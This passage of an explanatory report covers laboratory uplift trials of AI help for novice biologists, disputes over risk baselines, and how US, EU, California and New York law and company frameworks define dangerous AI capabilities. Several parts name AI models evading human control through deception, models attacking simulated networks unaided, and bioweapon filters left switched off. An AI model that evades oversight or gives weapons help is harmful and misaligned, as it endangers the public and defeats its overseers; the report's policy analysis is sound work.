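Other results show some sign that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step.

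To use this partial evidence, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the five tasks together. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest handicap and a considerable benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Gains on single tasks can multiply along a chain, as in the invented example, but the same statistical model's estimate for the whole core sequence was no higher, at 1.32.

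The low completion rates left the trial much less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists over a summer, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect that still matters.

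### Why help on paper shrinks in the laboratory

A model can answer a written question by itself, so the person only has to pass the answer on. In a laboratory, the person has to carry out the instructions, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Some of this depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because videos can show movements instead of just describing them.

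Experimental material is also messier than an exam question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points out that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found a similar gap among researchers, who used AI a great deal but got less help from it in the laboratory.

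Bad advice was another cause, but its importance became clear only in November 2026. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They looked at a task in which participants first had to choose the right materials, which requires analysis but no manual skill.

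In the original coding, 56 members of the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%.

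Nobody can tell whether the misled participants would have failed later anyway. But wrong advice is a much less lasting obstacle than lack of practice, because developers can fix it with a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might well show more uplift.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected novices to find difficult. Yet about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and paid time to practise. Inexperience was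 clearly still a barrier in 2025, though the trial can't show how much of that barrier remains with current models.

Developers' own assessments have become less reassuring since then. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's risks and abilities released with it in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but doesn't think it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. These judgements are based on many tests, but they don't measure how often people would succeed in a lab. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI has also seen stronger performance on biology questions, though the models it tested still struggled to complete a laboratory design task from start to finish.

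### The dispute over the baseline

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argued in 2024 that a model's danger must be measured against existing tools. OpenAI adopted the same principle for its GPT-4 study. The comparison seems necessary because testers can get almost any capable model to produce alarming text about pathogens. Mouton and colleagues collected some of these outputs and found that they generally matched what was already on the internet. Without the comparison, they might have counted that text as a new danger.

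Critics reply that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the risk by 20% compared with the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply the risk by about six. If every developer compares its new model only with what is already available, nobody is responsible for the total.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in tests of chemical and biological risk the model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Compared only with that model, Opus 5.5 therefore added little danger. But Anthropic also judged it against a fixed level of capability, and gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as its other recent models.

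Comparing every model with an internet free of AI also solves the problem, and most of the trials above did this. But such a trial estimates what AI as a whole has added, and can't isolate the newest model's contribution. Search engines also now show AI-written answers by default, and Hong and colleagues had to block them on every device, so their control group used an internet that hardly anyone uses any more.

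Both quantities are useful, for different decisions. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know what it adds to the models already available, because withholding it achieves little if a free one is just as helpful. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines or on screening orders of biological materials needs the total. The critics are right that reporting the first figure at every release can hide the second. That is a reason to report both, but it doesn't weaken the case for having a baseline.

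Another criticism is that rare successes matter more than averages. In the invented example, AI raised the chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3.2%. Few attackers would notice the difference, but if ten people tried independently, the chance of at least one success would rise from about 10% to 28%. A trial with 77 people in each group can't reliably detect changes in an outcome that happens once in a thousand attempts, even though one such outcome could kill more people than all ordinary terrorist attacks in a year.

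How much uplift matters depends on how many people attempt an attack. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years used a biological weapon, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero. AI could also increase the number of attempts by making an attack look more feasible, and no uplift trial measures this effect.

Averages can also hide who benefits. In OpenAI's study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but only the biologists had a version that didn't refuse. The 2025 laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant methods, so it doesn't estimate the benefit to trained biologists, who start much closer to success and can more easily catch a model's mistakes. Defenders of marginal risk can fairly reply that even an exceptional success must be compared with what the same people could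 have done without a model. The best team in the RAND exercise, for example, had a language model but seems to have succeeded mainly by reading.

### Systems that act alone

Uplift trials measure what people can do with an AI system's help, so they are a poor guide to what the system could do alone. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often made the models' answers worse, so a trial of assisted novices can understate what the model can do. In cyber-offense, AISI has observed models breaking into a simulated network unaided, so the number of steps a person could complete with help is not the relevant measure.

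Testers have begun to study models that direct biology work themselves, though someone or something must still handle the samples. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes, with no human steering once a run had begun. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most would-be attackers don't have. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift in this test.

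## Dangerous capabilities in law and company rules

Governments and companies need thresholds to decide which models require extra protection before one causes a disaster. Since 2023, several laws and the leading developers' safety policies have tied that decision to dangerous capabilities. The laws and policies differ on which capabilities matter and how to recognise a model that has them.

### Dual-use foundation models

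President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) contained an early legal definition. A "dual-use foundation model" had broad training data, generally learned by self-supervision (from raw data, without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and was applicable in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

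- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these capabilities. That makes sense for a definition of capability, because users can bypass safeguards and thieves can remove them from a stolen model.

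In export control, "dual use" has long described goods with both civil and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. Almost any general-purpose model is dual-use in that sense, since an army can use one to translate documents. The order's test was much narrower because it depended on how well a model performed dangerous tasks.

The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the trained model against theft, and the results of their safety tests. Because a company can't test a model before training it, the order provisionally applied these duties to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional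 Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products and services built on the models.

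Taken literally, this means a model that could help someone make a weapon would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities once much better models came out, even though it would be just as dangerous. The Act limits the problem by presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

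The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories must assess four risks in particular:

- CBRN weapons, including making attacks easier for malicious people;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber-offense, especially large or sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure;
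- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The first three closely match the examples in the American order. The fourth goes beyond them, and the experiments in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters suggest that the EU was right to include it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following: give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would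 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The oversight condition leaves a gap. If a criminal closely supervises a model while it attacks a hospital network, the attack doesn't meet that part of the definition, however much the model helped. The definition does cover a model's help to a weapons expert, even if the expert supervises every step.

SB 53 also excludes the risk from information that is already publicly available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This is a version of marginal risk in which a developer can cite a library book as the existing source but not a rival's chatbot, so the baseline doesn't rise with each new model release.

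California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect the following January, according to the *New York Law Journal* (2025). The law requires large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but the company chooses the thresholds. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while enabling government bodies to check their claims.

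New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). One difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

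| Law | Trigger | Capabilities named | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Provisionally, 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | CBRN weapons, cyber-offense, evasion of human control | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | In the Code of Practice: CBRN, loss of control, cyber-offense, harmful manipulation | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
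| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Expert-level CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

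Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These state laws face some federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

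### Compute as a stand-in for capability

All four laws use computing power, or compute, to help decide which models they cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's, so it can be presumed a systemic risk in the EU without counting as a frontier model in California.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that methods become three times as efficient every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

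In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Radar Digital reports the disclosure in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the figure can be fairly compared with the law's threshold.

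Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold, as a reply to the post points out, and one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a report only for new frontier models, so it may not require one for most of the year's Claude releases. When the law was new, people worried instead that the threshold would come to cover too many developers, a risk that Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discussed.

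There is still a good case for using compute. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to book and pay for the chips. The number is simple to calculate, and outsiders can check it against hardware records. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider these three qualities when it recommends updates to the definitions, which it must start doing by 1 January 2027. Capability tests have none of these qualities, because they come after training, they require a lot of skill, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try very hard.

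Compute is therefore most useful for deciding which models to test, and capability for deciding what to do next. Testing a harmless model wastes some money, while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous, so it makes sense to set the compute threshold fairly low. On that reasoning, the EU's threshold of 10^25 is better than one of 10^26, and its power to designate models below the threshold is better still. California has no equivalent power, although its legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

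Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use it to help set common limits, and pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss tracks capability more closely than compute does, because it captures improvements in training methods. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much better at hacking without its pretraining loss changing.

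### How companies use thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion as a tracked category. A model is rated "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. OpenAI has rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. AISI's December 2026 report on its Zero Energy network supports that judgement.

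The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for CBRN weapons, cyber-offense, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Before releasing a model that reaches one of the levels for misuse, the company has to make a documented case that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Some levels also call for stronger protection against theft of the model.

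Anthropic used to have a similar policy, in which fixed capability thresholds triggered fixed sets of safeguards. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk assessments (see *Section 2*). Anthropic now publishes these assessments in regular Risk Reports covering all its models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised two thresholds. The AI research threshold now concerns whether AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons now concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the first change acceptable but worries that the second ignores other ways a model could help someone develop a new weapon. He also expects that if a model technically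 crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

His concern is reasonable, because a threshold is useful as a commitment only if the company keeps to it when that is inconvenient. SB 53 offers limited protection, because large developers must follow their published frameworks but can change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

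In an official filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the revised threshold for AI research, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. A law that assesses models one at a time could easily miss this kind of change.

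Companies also judge the evidence against their own thresholds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of the risk from automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the assessment did not contain enough evidence to show this. METR based its own conclusion partly on tests it had run. This is a good argument for outside evaluation, even when the company is right.

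A well-chosen threshold does not help if the safeguard it requires is switched off. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, according to the investor site Webull.

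### When a rival releases first

All three companies allow themselves some flexibility to respond to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

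Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its requirements in some cases where a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Its February 2026 policy went further and dropped the general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company now commits to delaying development mainly where it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

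The argument for such clauses is that weakening safeguards adds little risk when a rival's weakly protected model is already available. This depends on the rival's model being equally useful for the dangerous task, which is hard to establish from outside. A second weakly protected model also gives attackers another chance if the first one refuses or its developer bans them. OpenAI's conditions address part of this problem, and its promise to stay more protective than the rival at least prevents companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards to match each other. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

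### The US government's actions in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It encourages developers of advanced models to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

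Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that this is a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, because a company deciding whether to offer early access now knows that the government may be able to stop the model's release anyway.

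By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released.

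### How much harm counts

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| The 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, "extreme" harm | Tens of thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
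| The Delphi survey of experts, "catastrophic" outcome | More than a million killed | $100 billion |

The survey's threshold for deaths is about 20,000 times California's threshold for deaths and injuries, but its financial threshold is only 100 times California's. A chemical attack that killed 50,000 people would count as extreme harm under Shevlane and colleagues' definition but fall below the survey's threshold for deaths. A wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would reach the survey's financial threshold but probably not Shevlane and colleagues'. The experts' estimate of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030 therefore can't be used as the probability of the events that SB 53 or the 2023 paper covers.

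California's much lower threshold suits the law's requirements, which are mostly that developers assess risks, publish their findings and follow their own rules. The possibility of 50 deaths is enough to justify that. Withholding a model that millions of people would find useful is a far more drastic step, and justifying it takes either a larger possible harm or a higher probability. SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be, beyond requiring the risk to be "foreseeable and material". Two companies could therefore read the same test results and disagree about whether the law's definition applies.
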